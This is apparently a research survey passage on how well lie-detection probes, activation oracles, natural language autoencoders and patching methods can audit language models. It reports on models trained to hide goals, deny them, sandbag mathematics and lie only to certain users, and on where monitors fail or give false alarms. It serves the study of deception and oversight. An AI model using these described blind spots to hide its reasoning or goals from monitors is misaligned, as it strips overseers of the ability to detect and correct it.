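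On rival trials, the labels for truth and for the prescribed answer are always opposite, so their AUCs sum to one. Suppose the probe gives scores of 0.2 and 0.6 on two trials where the bit is 1, and 0.5 and 0.9 on two where it is 0. The bit-1 trial has the higher score in one of the four possible pairs, so the AUC for truth is 0.25. Labeling the same trials by the prescribed answer reverses every comparison and gives an AUC of 0.75. The two AUCs therefore describe the same result.

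Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards for playing the game until it answered falsely on every rival trial in the test. At the last layer, a truth probe fitted on ally trials had an average AUC of 0.006 on rival trials. This does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth, because a probe fitted on ally and rival trials together scored 1.000 on the same activations. That probe cannot simply be adding up who is asking and what the answer will be, because the true bit is 1 when the model will answer 1 to an ally or 0 to a rival, and no weighted sum of those two facts reproduces this pattern.

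The second probe had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison is not quite fair. It also needed labelled lies, which are not available to someone monitoring a model that has never been caught lying. And because the prompt states the bit, the probe may be reading a retained copy of the prompt. In another version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. A probe on a Gemma model instructed to deceive stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. This delay is evidence against simple copying, but none of the models deceived reliably in that version.

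Refitting a probe for each condition can also produce false differences between conditions. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 sets of instructions and compared two kinds of probe on rival trials. A single probe, fitted once on another set of instructions and left unchanged, had AUCs between 0.875 and 1.000 on all 14. Ally probes refitted for each set had AUCs from 0.080 to 1.000, a spread that could be mistaken for evidence that some instructions made the model hide the truth. For one set, both the refitted and the fixed probe were perfect on ally trials, but on the same rival trials the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe scored 0.986.

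### Earlier probes under a shared persona

Von Klinski and colleagues looked for similar confusions in eight earlier probes. They collected 8,916 answers from three language models, half from the ordinary assistant and half from 15 personas with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist and an astronomer who thinks the Sun goes round the Earth. Most of the probes separated the two halves well, but they could have done so from the prompt alone, since every false answer followed a persona prompt and every true one followed the assistant's. The researchers therefore placed both the true and the false answer after the same persona prompt and tested the probes again.

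Three further tests set truth against something that usually accompanies it. In the likelihood test, earlier examples in the conversation make the false answer the more probable one. In the persona-belief test, the prompt describes a character who privately holds a false belief and may or may not voice it. In the compliance test, the model has to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets, and the probe must prefer "(13)" to "[11]". These are some of the AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

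| Probe | Separate prompts | Shared persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo, instruction pairs | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Apollo, role-play stories | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Did-You-Lie | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| DolusChat | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

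Cooney and colleagues' Did-You-Lie method prompts the model to say whether it has just lied and reads the activation at its yes or no. The DolusChat probe is named after its training dataset, which pairs a truthful and a deceptive answer to the same prompt. Its performance barely drops when both answers share a persona, which makes sense because the prompt cannot reveal the label in the training data. It still fails the compliance test badly, as does every other earlier probe except a minimal one that ranked answers backwards on the original persona data.

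The new probe was trained on simple true and false statements, together with questions whose prompts call for the wrong answer, so that the correct answer is both non-compliant and unlikely. This applies Jayabahu's remedy in another setting by adding training cases in which the competing labels differ. The probe was designed to be insensitive to compliance and likelihood, so its perfect scores on those tests are unsurprising, and its 0.976 under a shared persona is stronger evidence. Other confusions probably remain. On a newer model, Gemma 4 31B, Did-You-Lie was nearly perfect on all three special tests but scored 0.171 under the shared persona.

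A probe that scores below 0.5 here may be detecting a different property from the one being tested. If the persona's beliefs are the standard, the labels flip and Did-You-Lie's score changes from 0.328 to 0.672. It may therefore be a mediocre detector of statements that the current persona would reject.

### Reference models with checked beliefs

Many reference models used in audits deny their hidden behaviour, but this is a lie only if the model represents the behaviour as its own. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of these models and found little evidence that they represent it this way. Llama 3.3 70B, the base model for AuditBench and several others, is unreliable when reporting on its own behaviour. An unmodified copy falsely confessed to AuditBench behaviours on 17.5–20% of the relevant questions, while two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%.

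They therefore trained 13 new reference models from two versions of Qwen that write out their reasoning before they answer. One model believes that its user is a woman, and acknowledges this in its reasoning but denies it in its answer. When asked for the French translation of a sentence about going to the bakery, it uses the feminine "allée". On new tasks of this kind, the gender models trained from the older Qwen acted on the belief in 60% of cases, and those trained from the newer one did so in 78%. Models that deliberately underperform at mathematics reasoned about doing so on 94% of new questions.

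Cooney and colleagues compared lies told by these models with lies that the unmodified Qwen models told under instructions or pressure in the prompt. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.5. The medians were:

| Detector | Prompted lies, balanced accuracy | Trained lies, balanced accuracy | Prompted lies, AUC | Trained lies, AUC |
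|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The last detector uses the probabilities of the model's yes and no answers to 50 questions unrelated to the lie, rather than activations. A separate language model that read the written reasoning did best on trained lies, at 0.82. It had an advantage because the researchers had used the same reasoning to verify the models' beliefs and had removed responses whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief.

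Apollo's probe still scores a lie the model was trained to tell above an honest answer about three times in four, but at its threshold it barely beats guessing. It therefore fails partly because the threshold was set on ordinary chats and does not suit these conversations. When Cooney and colleagues instead put the gender secret in the prompt of an unmodified Qwen, Apollo's probe still had a balanced accuracy of 0.50, while Did-You-Lie reached 0.85. They conclude that Apollo's probe does not generalise to this kind of lie at all, and that fine-tuning had lowered Did-You-Lie's accuracy.

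On prompted lies, all the detectors tended to work better on more capable models. Across 31 open-weight models, ranging from 2 billion to a trillion parameters, balanced accuracy had rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71 with a general capability index. The trend is loose. Kimi K2.6 had the highest index, 54, but Did-You-Lie scored only 0.73 on it, compared with 0.93 on Qwen 3.5 27B, which had an index of 42. No one has shown that the trend holds for trained lies.

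Checking a model's beliefs is also circular, as Cooney and colleagues acknowledge, because showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore build test cases only from lies that some method already exposes, and these may be easier to detect than the lies that matter most.

### Instructed and spontaneous lies

A lie detector can score well on average across different kinds of lies and still fail on one of them. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, used lie probes to select answers for closer review before a model learned from them. On deceptive answers the models had generated themselves, the overall AUC was 0.94 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.98 for Llama-3.3-70B.

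Most of these answers followed an added instruction to deceive. The smaller model deceived without one in only 271 of 2,979 cases, and the larger in 122 of 2,928. Hollinsworth and colleagues then scored the two groups separately, comparing each deceptive answer with the truthful answer to the same prompt. The AUCs were 0.90 to 1.00 for instructed deception. Depending on the probe's training data, the AUCs for spontaneous deception were 0.54 and 0.61 on the smaller model and 0.53 and 0.72 on the larger. At the working threshold, the probe flagged 9% of the spontaneous cases on the smaller model and 2% on the larger.

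The overall AUC could be high even if the probe could not detect spontaneous deception, because spontaneous cases make up only 4.2% of the larger model's deceptive answers. A probe that was perfect on instructed deception and guessed on the rest would have an overall AUC of 0.958 × 1 + 0.042 × 0.5 = 0.98.

Hollinsworth and colleagues do not take this as strong evidence that the probe is broken, because the cases it missed are subtle. In one, a religious leader asks how safely a system has handled donated goods, after the system let through explosives disguised as religious artifacts. The "truthful" and "deceptive" answers disclose this in nearly the same words, and the probe scored both 0.09. It is hard to see what a lie detector should have found. Many other cases mislead by omission or euphemism, so they need not contain a false statement. The gap could therefore mean that the probe detects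 traces of the instruction, that the labels cover more than lying, or both.

Spontaneous deception was easier to detect in a smaller study, *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026), which gave Llama-3.1-70B scenarios with either an instruction to deceive or only an incentive to. A probe fitted to spontaneous cases reached a balanced accuracy of 0.934 on new spontaneous cases and 0.980 on instructed ones. The best probe fitted to instructed cases reached 0.893 on spontaneous ones. Luikham's scenarios may simply have produced clearer lies. A probe that read the last token of the prompt, before the model had answered, scored only 0.530, so the scenarios alone did not reveal whether the model would deceive.

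The instructed probe did much worse at classifying the type of deception. It correctly classified 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions, compared with 100% of both in the instructed cases. Testing on more instructed examples would not reveal this weakness.

### Wider data and richer probes

The strongest results so far come from *Telling FIBS*, published in October 2026. Its training set has 163,016 conversations from 28 sources. In about three-quarters of them, someone asks the model a follow-up question, such as whether it answered accurately. "Yes" is honest after a true answer and a lie after a false one, and the reverse holds for "No". The dataset includes all four combinations, so a detector can't infer the label from the first answer or the reply alone. The researchers also balanced the honest and deceptive examples for length and number of messages.

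The researchers tested four kinds of probe. The simplest averages linear probes from several layers at one token. The most flexible, the axial probe, is a small transformer that combines activations across both tokens and layers. Nearly all the lies in the training data contradict something in the conversation or a well-known fact, but the researchers also tested the probes on lies that no reader could identify from the text. In one test, two reference models deny the same hidden goal, but only one has it. With the written reasoning removed, the axial probe distinguished the denials with an AUC of 0.995.

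*Telling FIBS* used eight reference models, including seven types from Cooney and colleagues, and compared each model's denial of its own goal with its denials of goals it did not have. The axial probe's AUC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five models, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two models with a secret about the user's gender, and 0.63 on the model that underperforms at mathematics. These figures are not directly comparable with those of Cooney and colleagues, because *Telling FIBS* kept only the lies that a reader of the model's reasoning had flagged. Still, the median of 0.908 suggests that much of the earlier failure came from narrow training data and simple probes.

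Reading the activations may not have been necessary, however. When the researchers asked each model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No", the median AUC was 0.913. The results therefore don't show that the probe works better than asking on these models, although the axial probe beat this baseline on some smaller models that had changed an exam answer because of a hint.

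All of these scores come from models that had not learned to avoid the detector being tested, and training a model against a detector can make the detector less reliable.

### Whether lying is one internal state

Lying, as defined here, is a mismatch between what a model represents and what it asserts. Suppose a network recorded only whether p is true and whether it is asserting p. No weighted sum of these two numbers can detect a mismatch, just as no weighted sum of the asker and the answer gives the secret bit. A linear lie probe can therefore work only if the network has already computed the mismatch, or something that tends to accompany it, such as disobedience or an improbable choice of words. A nonlinear probe might compute the mismatch itself. Its success would then show that the network records both p's truth and its own assertion, but not that it represents its own statement as a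 lie.

Luikham's measurements give some support to a common core. While the model was answering, the directions for instructed and spontaneous deception had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with 0.01 expected by chance. A cosine of 0.52 means that 27% of one direction's squared length lies along the other, so most of each direction is unshared. The shared part could be something broader than lying.

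Luikham steered the model by taking directions from the last token of the prompt and adding them to its activations. In scenarios with only an incentive to deceive, the direction from instructed fabrication raised the average fabrication score from 6 to 85 out of 100, and the direction from spontaneous fabrication raised it to 46. But the two directions were almost perpendicular at that token in the one layer for which Luikham gives the figure. Different changes inside a network can apparently produce the same kind of deception, so similar behaviour is weak evidence of a single internal state.

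A model's beliefs may also vary with context, which complicates the belief half of the definition. For *Telling FIBS*, the researchers trained a model to steer business customers towards renting from Bird Labs, a fictional cloud company, and to deny doing so. With free users, it behaved like the original model. The axial probe caught 94% of the lies when the model denied the goal to business customers, at a 2% false-positive rate, but flagged only 2% of the same denials to free users. The researchers suggest that the character the model adopts for free users "believes" it has no such goal. If so, the probe is right in both cases, and the model's belief about whether it has a hidden goal depends on the type of user.

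## Tests of instruments that describe activations in words

A lie probe scores one property that its maker chose in advance. Activation oracles and natural language autoencoders (NLAs) instead return sentences, and a single paragraph can contain half a dozen claims about a model. False claims read as well as true ones, so researchers need another way to tell which to believe.

### How the two instruments learn

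Researchers train an oracle on questions about activations to which they already know the answers. This training directly rewards true answers, but an oracle's answer about a hidden goal is reliable only if the skill it learned carries over to that question.

An NLA learns without known answers. Its verbaliser turns an activation into text, and its reconstructor turns the text back into an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the verbaliser at first wrote nonsense, so they gave both parts a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 read truncated passages and described what a language model would be "thinking about" at the point where each one stopped. The verbaliser learned to write this description from the passage's last activation, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the description. Claude never saw the activations, so its descriptions were guesses based on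 the text.

The main stage of training does not use Claude's descriptions. The verbaliser receives an activation h at the point where a word would normally enter the network, and writes several descriptions of it. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one under study, reads each description and returns an estimate ĥ. Each description earns

reward = −‖h − ĥ‖²

Reinforcement learning makes descriptions with higher rewards more likely, while regression adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the same error. If the activation h and its estimate ĥ both have length 1, the error equals 2(1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between them. An estimate 22 degrees from the activation has an error of 0.15, and one at right angles to it has an error of 2.

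A false statement therefore lowers the reward only if it moves the estimate further from the activation.

### What the inventors found

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether descriptions become more informative as reconstruction improves. They used five tasks with known answers, and scores on all five rose during training, though sometimes only slightly. On a classification task, the score for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. A language model that only read the original text would probably do well on all five tasks, so they can be used to compare NLAs but not to show that an NLA is needed.

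The researchers also looked for a private code that the reconstructor can decode but a human reader would misunderstand. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse, so the reconstructor does not depend much on exact wording.

False statements were common, and their rate stayed roughly flat during training. For Opus 4.6, the text supported 64% of claims about its theme, 28% of claims that named a person or thing, and 24% of claims about details. One description correctly said that a passage was about Korean historical records but named a source that the passage never mentioned. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read descriptions for recurring themes and look for independent evidence before accepting a specific claim.

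Another test examined whether the reconstructor could be used to check individual claims in a description. On average, deleting a true claim increased the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one, but the differences were too noisy to tell true claims from false ones within a single description. All the claims were about the input text, so the results do not give an error rate for claims about the model's reasoning.

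The best evidence that NLAs are useful comes from a repeat of the 2025 auditing game, in which another language model looked for the target's hidden objective. The target, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, had learned about the grader's biases from documents about a fictional Oxford study. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, auditors with an NLA succeeded 12–15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other tools. Some of the NLA's descriptions mentioned the Oxford study.

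However, this NLA started as a copy of the target, so its own weights already contained knowledge of the study. Its mention of the study might have come from the activation or from those weights. Giving it activations from an ordinary Haiku model would help separate these explanations. The source may not matter to an auditor looking for leads, but it matters for a claim about what a particular activation contains.

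### Starting from false descriptions

A later experiment directly tested whether good reconstruction requires true descriptions. Researchers used the inventors' released code to train NLAs on the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, changing only the descriptions used for the warm start. One NLA started with Claude's sincere guesses, and another with descriptions that the researchers had told Claude to make implausible.

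After the warm start, the NLA with implausible descriptions was far behind, explaining 33% of the variation in activations compared with 61%. Reinforcement learning then closed most of the gap. To measure truthfulness, Claude Opus 4.8 split the descriptions of 1,000 new texts into separate claims and judged each one:

| Starting descriptions | Variation explained at the end | Plausible claims after warm start | Plausible claims at the end |
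|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 70% | 21% | 7.6% |
| Implausible | 68% | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The second NLA reconstructed activations almost as well as the first even though 99.3% of its claims were implausible, so the reconstruction scores alone could not have shown which NLA had learned from false descriptions. The first NLA's claims also became less plausible during the stage that was supposed to improve them. Most of what was true in its descriptions seems to have come from Claude's reading of the texts, and reconstruction training did little to preserve it.

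Training removed some kinds of false statement. When the researchers added a sentence about destroying Carthage to every starting description, it disappeared within the first 12% of reinforcement learning. A sentence that is the same in every description carries no information about a particular activation, so the verbaliser can drop it without making the reconstruction worse. However, a false statement that varies with the text can still help the reconstructor.

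Even in the implausible descriptions, Claude nearly always quoted the passage's last word correctly, and this accurate information may account for much of the result. An NLA that started with only the final paragraphs of Claude's sincere descriptions, which concern the end of the passage, explained 67% of the variation.

The exact percentages probably do not apply to larger models. The claims from the Opus 4.6 NLA were far more accurate than those from either Qwen NLA, yet it explained only 61% of the variation. This is further evidence that reconstruction scores are a poor guide to whether an NLA's claims are true.

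### Identifying an activation and explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, give a general reason for these results. They imagine a description with two claims, that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor to find the activation. If so, someone could delete the second claim, or replace it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, without changing the score. An intervention could distinguish these two explanations because they predict different effects on the model's output.

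One of the inventors' experiments seems to answer this objection. They told Opus 4.6 in a prompt that even numbers earn a reward, then asked it for an odd number, and it usually gave an even one. When they steered the model by editing the NLA's description to say that even numbers earn a penalty, it gave odd numbers more often than when steered in a random direction. Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited words had an effect, but point out that the model may have reacted as it would to a new instruction. The experiment shows that the words correspond to something that influences the answer, but not that the original activation contained a belief about rewards.

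Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured the difference between identifying and explaining on a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The study used the reconstructor as the judge because, unlike a human reader, it had been trained alongside the verbaliser and its output could be compared with the real activation. A description counted as better if its reconstruction was closer to that activation.

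The judge preferred an activation's own description to descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. Given 40 activations to choose from, it matched a description to the right one 95% of the time. Denamganaï then had another model change one claim in each description, for example by replacing "trademark" with "copyright". The judge preferred the original to the altered version 60.2% of the time, which is consistent with guessing because the 95% interval, 47% to 73%, includes 50%. It still matched the altered descriptions to the right activation among 40 about 95% of the time.

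Geometry explains why one false word matters so little. The reconstruction typically missed the true activation by 22 degrees. Changing one word moved it by about 1.6 degrees, in a direction nearly perpendicular to the existing error. If the two are exactly perpendicular, the new angle is

arccos(cos 22° × cos 1.6°) = 22.06°

The error therefore grows by only 0.06 degrees, which is also the average increase that Denamganaï measured for descriptions with one false claim. Light paraphrases that kept every claim intact increased the error by 1.78 degrees, so the score penalised rewording more than a false claim.

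Denamganaï assumes that the original descriptions were true, which is doubtful given how many false claims other NLAs make. If an original claim was already false, the judge had to choose between two falsehoods. If only a quarter of the original claims were true and the judge chose at random on the rest, a score of 60.2% would mean that it chose the true claim about 91% of the time when there was one. The experiment clearly shows that a description can identify an activation despite a false claim, but it is weaker evidence about how well the reconstructor distinguishes true claims from false ones.

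### Crossing truth with grounding

A claim's truth and its effect on reconstruction are separate questions. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, calls a claim grounded if changing it to a false alternative, or otherwise reversing it, lowers the reconstruction score by more than a set threshold. In the following invented example, the text is a bakery owner's email about a trademark, the original score is 0.84 and the threshold is 0.05:

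| Claim | Changed to | New score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text asks a legal question | A cookery question | 0.61 | True and grounded |
| It concerns a trademark | A copyright | 0.84 | True but not grounded |
| It comes from a contract | A diary | 0.70 | False but grounded |
| The writer is called James | Called Peter | 0.84 | False and not grounded |

The false claim about a contract might be grounded because the verbaliser and reconstructor have come to use "contract" as a signal for formal legal language. "Grounded" here describes the reconstructor's response, so the activation might contain the fact that the email is about a trademark even if the reconstructor does not use it.

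Dingeto tested 1,517 specific claims from the released Qwen NLA and found that only about 2% were grounded. The true figure is probably higher, because the same kind of test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. The details may often be missing from the activation itself, since probes recovered specific facts roughly a third as well as the general subject. A verbaliser that must write several detailed sentences about such an activation has to get some of the details from elsewhere.

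Dingeto found false but grounded claims in all five standard training runs on small artificial models where every fact was known. When Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one that had never seen the verbaliser's descriptions, the share of grounded claims in the affected categories fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims stayed grounded. The false claims had served as a code between the verbaliser and the original reconstructor.

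A paraphrase test can miss a code based on false content. Rewriting "it comes from a contract" as "its source is a legal agreement" keeps the false claim, and perhaps the signal too. The inventors' tests with paraphrases and French translations are therefore good evidence against a code based on odd wording, but weaker evidence against this kind.

### How much confidence to place in an oracle's answer

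Oracles normally give no indication of how likely an answer is to be right. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech compared five ways to add one in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026). They used models trained to give hints about a secret word without naming it, and asked four oracles to identify the word from the activations. They tested each method on 6,000 samples per oracle, combining 20 words, 100 prompts and three versions of the question.

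A confidence score is well calibrated if, for example, answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. To measure calibration error, the researchers sorted answers into ten groups by confidence, found the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. They also used the AUC to measure how well confidence separated correct answers from incorrect ones. The ranges cover the four oracles:

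| Source of confidence | Correct answers | AUC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for 20 listed words | 53–65% | 0.92–0.96 | 0.08–0.13 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 22–43% | 0.72–0.89 | 0.06–0.18 |
| Probability of the written answer | 22–43% | 0.67–0.91 | 0.04–0.26 |
| Probability of the label "very high" | 22–43% | 0.64–0.81 | 0.07–0.43 |
| A number the oracle writes | 22–43% | 0.40–0.53 | 0.56–0.78 |

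The oracles' numerical confidence scores were useless. One oracle gave a score of "100" almost every time but was right on only 21.7% of samples, a calibration error of 1 − 0.217 = 0.783. Another gave higher scores on average when it was wrong than when it was right.

Scoring a list of possible words worked best. When an oracle writes freely, generic words such as "secret" and "password" take probability away from the right answer. Excluding those words let the oracle find the secret in a third to a half of the cases it had missed. The oracles therefore had access to more information than they gave in their written answers.

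However, an auditor looking for an unknown goal cannot list the possible answers. The safest choice is then to measure agreement among repeated answers, which requires only five secret words with known answers to tune how varied the samples are. Every model in the experiment had a secret, so the results do not show how often an oracle would confidently report a secret that did not exist.

Oracles' free-text answers can also be too vague to score. Torrielli and colleagues cite a study by Jakkli and colleagues in which about half of the answers on safety tasks were too generic to check. In the NLA inventors' experiments with oracles, simple rewordings of the question changed scores by up to 10%.

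### False alarms and blind spots

The closest available evidence on false alarms is in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026). They subtracted an original model's activation from that of a version trained to hide a word, and asked an NLA to describe the difference. As a control, they counted how often the descriptions for each model named words that other models were hiding. For most models, the descriptions named the right word much more often than the others. But the NLA often named "book", and to a lesser extent "song", whichever word a model was hiding. Naming those two words for the models that did hide them is therefore weak evidence that the NLA detected them.

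Further training on activation differences, with a bonus for naming the right word, raised the share of the Qwen NLA's descriptions that named the right word from 9.2% to 35.8% on seven models it had not trained on. Most wrong words appeared in fewer than 2% of descriptions, but even a 2% rate can mislead an auditor who reads many of them. With four descriptions at each of 19 token positions, a wrong word with that rate will appear about 1.5 times on average. A single mention is therefore weak evidence unless the auditor knows how often the NLA uses that word for other models.

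Training an oracle on the model it will inspect can make it less accurate. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained oracles on activations from models that were each hiding one of five words. When the inspected models gave helpful hints and had been trained only on the secret-word task, an oracle trained on the unmodified model named the right word 94% of the time. Accuracy was 71% for oracles trained on models hiding a different word and 35% for those trained on models hiding the same word.

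A probe could still find the word inside these oracles, so the information had reached them but was missing from their answers. Removing the oracle's special training from layers 18 to 23 made the right word more probable again. The blind spot was also specific to the word rather than to the model. When one model hid both "leaf" and "moon", an oracle trained on "leaf" gave "moon" a much higher probability, and an oracle trained on "moon" did the reverse. The effect was weaker for models that refused to give hints. All the experiments used Qwen3-8B. The oracle may learn to ignore a word that is present in every training activation because it does not help to answer any particular training question. A permanent hidden goal might disappear from an oracle's answers in the same way.

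### Repairs proposed in 2026

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, train a decoder to rebuild the source text from an activation before anyone asks a question. A separate model then answers questions using only the rebuilt text, so a reader can check that text to see where a mistake entered. Training favours reconstructions that preserve the general meaning, answer questions about details, and contain the right names and numbers. Scores were up to 17.1 percentage points higher than the best earlier method's for general meaning, and up to 9.3 points higher for details. But after four rounds of training, 28–56% of the rebuilt texts from the larger decoders were highly repetitive. The method also treats the source text as the correct answer, so its scores don't measure thoughts that a model leaves unstated.

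Denamganaï suggests changing the NLA's objective to reward descriptions that help distinguish a true account from similar false ones. This would target the weakness directly, but it requires first knowing which accounts are true. Dingeto tried rewarding the verbaliser for grounded claims. The reward went up because the verbaliser reorganised its sentences, but grounding did not improve on an independent check.

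Dingeto's own repair changes the model being studied by training it with small linear predictors that keep chosen facts readable in its activations. On the small model Pythia-160M, this raised the share of true words in a new verbaliser's descriptions from 6% to 44%. A separate probe distinguished the true words from the false ones with an AUC of 0.965, compared with 0.823 without the repair. Keeping 64 chosen words readable did not clearly worsen the model's ordinary text prediction, but keeping 512 readable did. The benefit did not extend to words outside the chosen set, and further training without the predictors erased it within a few hundred steps. An auditor could use this method only for properties that the developer had thought to include, and would rely on the probe to check the verbaliser's words.

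## What interventions and mathematical results can settle

Probes and verbalisers read activations without changing them, so they can show only that an activation and a property are correlated. For example, a probe on layer 40 could perfectly predict whether a model will refuse a request even if no later layer uses the information the probe reads. Layer 10 may have encoded that the request mentions weapons, and this may both cause the refusal and leave a trace in layer 40 that the probe detects.

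When a researcher sets the layer-40 activation directly, it no longer depends on layer 10. If the model then refuses more or less often, some computation after layer 40 must depend on that activation. Patching and steering therefore give stronger evidence than correlation that an activation affects behavior, but they do not show what it represents or whether the network uses it the same way without intervention.

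### Necessity and sufficiency

An activation can be enough to produce a behaviour, and the behaviour can depend on it. Researchers score these separately. Definitions vary, but a common version compares two runs. In the full run, the prompt is "The capital of Peru is". In the blank run, the prompt names an invented country, so the model has no reason to prefer Lima. If d is the score for "Lima" minus the score for "Nairobi", then

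sufficiency = (d_restored − d_blank) / (d_full − d_blank)

necessity = (d_full − d_removed) / (d_full − d_blank)

The researcher measures d_restored after copying one activation from the full run into the blank run, and d_removed after copying the same activation from the blank run into the full run. Suppose d is 4 in the full run, 0 in the blank run, 3 after restoring and 3.6 after removing. Sufficiency is then 0.75 and necessity 0.1. The activation carries most of the information needed to answer "Lima", but removing it has little effect, presumably because the same information also reaches the output by another path.

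The two scores can disagree completely. Suppose units A and B each copy an input that is either 0 or 1, and the full run has an input of 1:

| Output of the circuit | Sufficiency of A | Necessity of A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if A or B is 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 only if A and B are both 1 | 0 | 1 |

B has the same scores as A. Someone who only removes single units will conclude that neither A nor B matters in the first circuit, and someone who only restores single units will conclude the same about the second.

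### A patch that works through the wrong path

Features rarely occupy a whole component, so researchers often patch one direction of an activation and leave the rest unchanged. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) uses a network with three hidden units to show how such a patch can succeed through a path that the network does not use.

The network takes a number x, computes the hidden activation (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃. The second unit is 0 for every input, so the output equals x and comes from the third unit alone. The first unit also holds x but doesn't affect the output. An intervention that set the second unit to a nonzero value would change the output.

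Patching along a direction v of length 1 replaces only the part of the activation that lies along v:

h_new = h + (v·h_source − v·h) v

Let the input be 1 and the source input 5, so h = (1, 0, 1) and h_source = (5, 0, 5). Let v be the unit vector (1, 1, 0)/√2. The two activations differ by 4/√2 along v, and multiplying that by v gives (2, 2, 0). The patched activation is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

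The network now behaves exactly as if its input were 5, although the third unit, the real path, still holds 1. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The patch takes the difference between the inputs from this unit and writes half of it into the second unit, which affects the output but normally has the same value for every input. Patching along either of these two units alone leaves the output at 1.

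No input produces the activation (3, 2, 1), but that isn't enough to spot the trick, because patching the third unit alone gives (1, 0, 5), which no input produces either. An input of 5 produces (5, 0, 5), which is also what patching the whole activation gives.

### The same effect in GPT-2

Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to find a direction along which patching changes the output in a chosen way. Any direction that produces this change meets the search objective, regardless of which path through the network produces it.

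Makelov and colleagues applied it to GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a shop and John then hands someone a bottle of milk, the model fills in "Mary" as the recipient. Wang and colleagues had already traced how it does this. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write into the residual stream which of the two name positions to ignore, and heads in layers 9 and 10 read this and copy the other name. The layer 8 MLP, a small network that processes each token separately, seemed to contribute almost nothing.

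The search found one direction inside this MLP and another in the residual stream just after layer 8. The table gives the average fall in the score gap between the right and wrong names. A fall of more than 100% means the wrong name scores higher on average.

| Patched part | Fall in score gap | Answers switched to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction, minus the part with no effect on the MLP's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
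| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream direction, minus the part that the name-copying heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream at that token | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Replacing everything in the MLP slightly strengthens the right answer, but replacing a single direction in it weakens the right answer considerably. Removing the part of that direction that cannot affect the MLP's output eliminates most of this weakening. The MLP's hidden layer has 3,072 dimensions and its output only 768, so at least 2,304 hidden dimensions have no effect on later layers. The residual stream direction keeps most of its effect in the same test.

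Makelov and colleagues also found directions along which patching makes a larger GPT-2 model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They showed that such patches are nearly equivalent to a popular method for editing facts in a model's weights. This helps explain the earlier finding that these edits work even in layers that do not seem to store the fact. A successful edit shows that changing a layer can change the model's answer, but not that the layer stores the fact.

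### The reply from the method's inventors

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, some of whom invented the search method, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They apply the test from the GPT-2 table to the three-unit network. The test removes the part of a direction that doesn't affect the output and patches with the remainder. For the direction (0, 0, 1), which is plainly the right one, the remainder is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with it gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the right direction loses 80% of its effect and fails the test.

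By the same calculation, the wrong direction (1, 1, 0) gives 2.6, so it does better than the right one. These numbers depend on leaving the remainder at its reduced length. Wu and colleagues expect the loss to grow if the remainder is rescaled to length 1, as in Makelov and colleagues' code, but in this network rescaling removes the loss. The patched activation becomes (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output becomes 5 for both directions, so both pass, and neither version of the test identifies the right direction.

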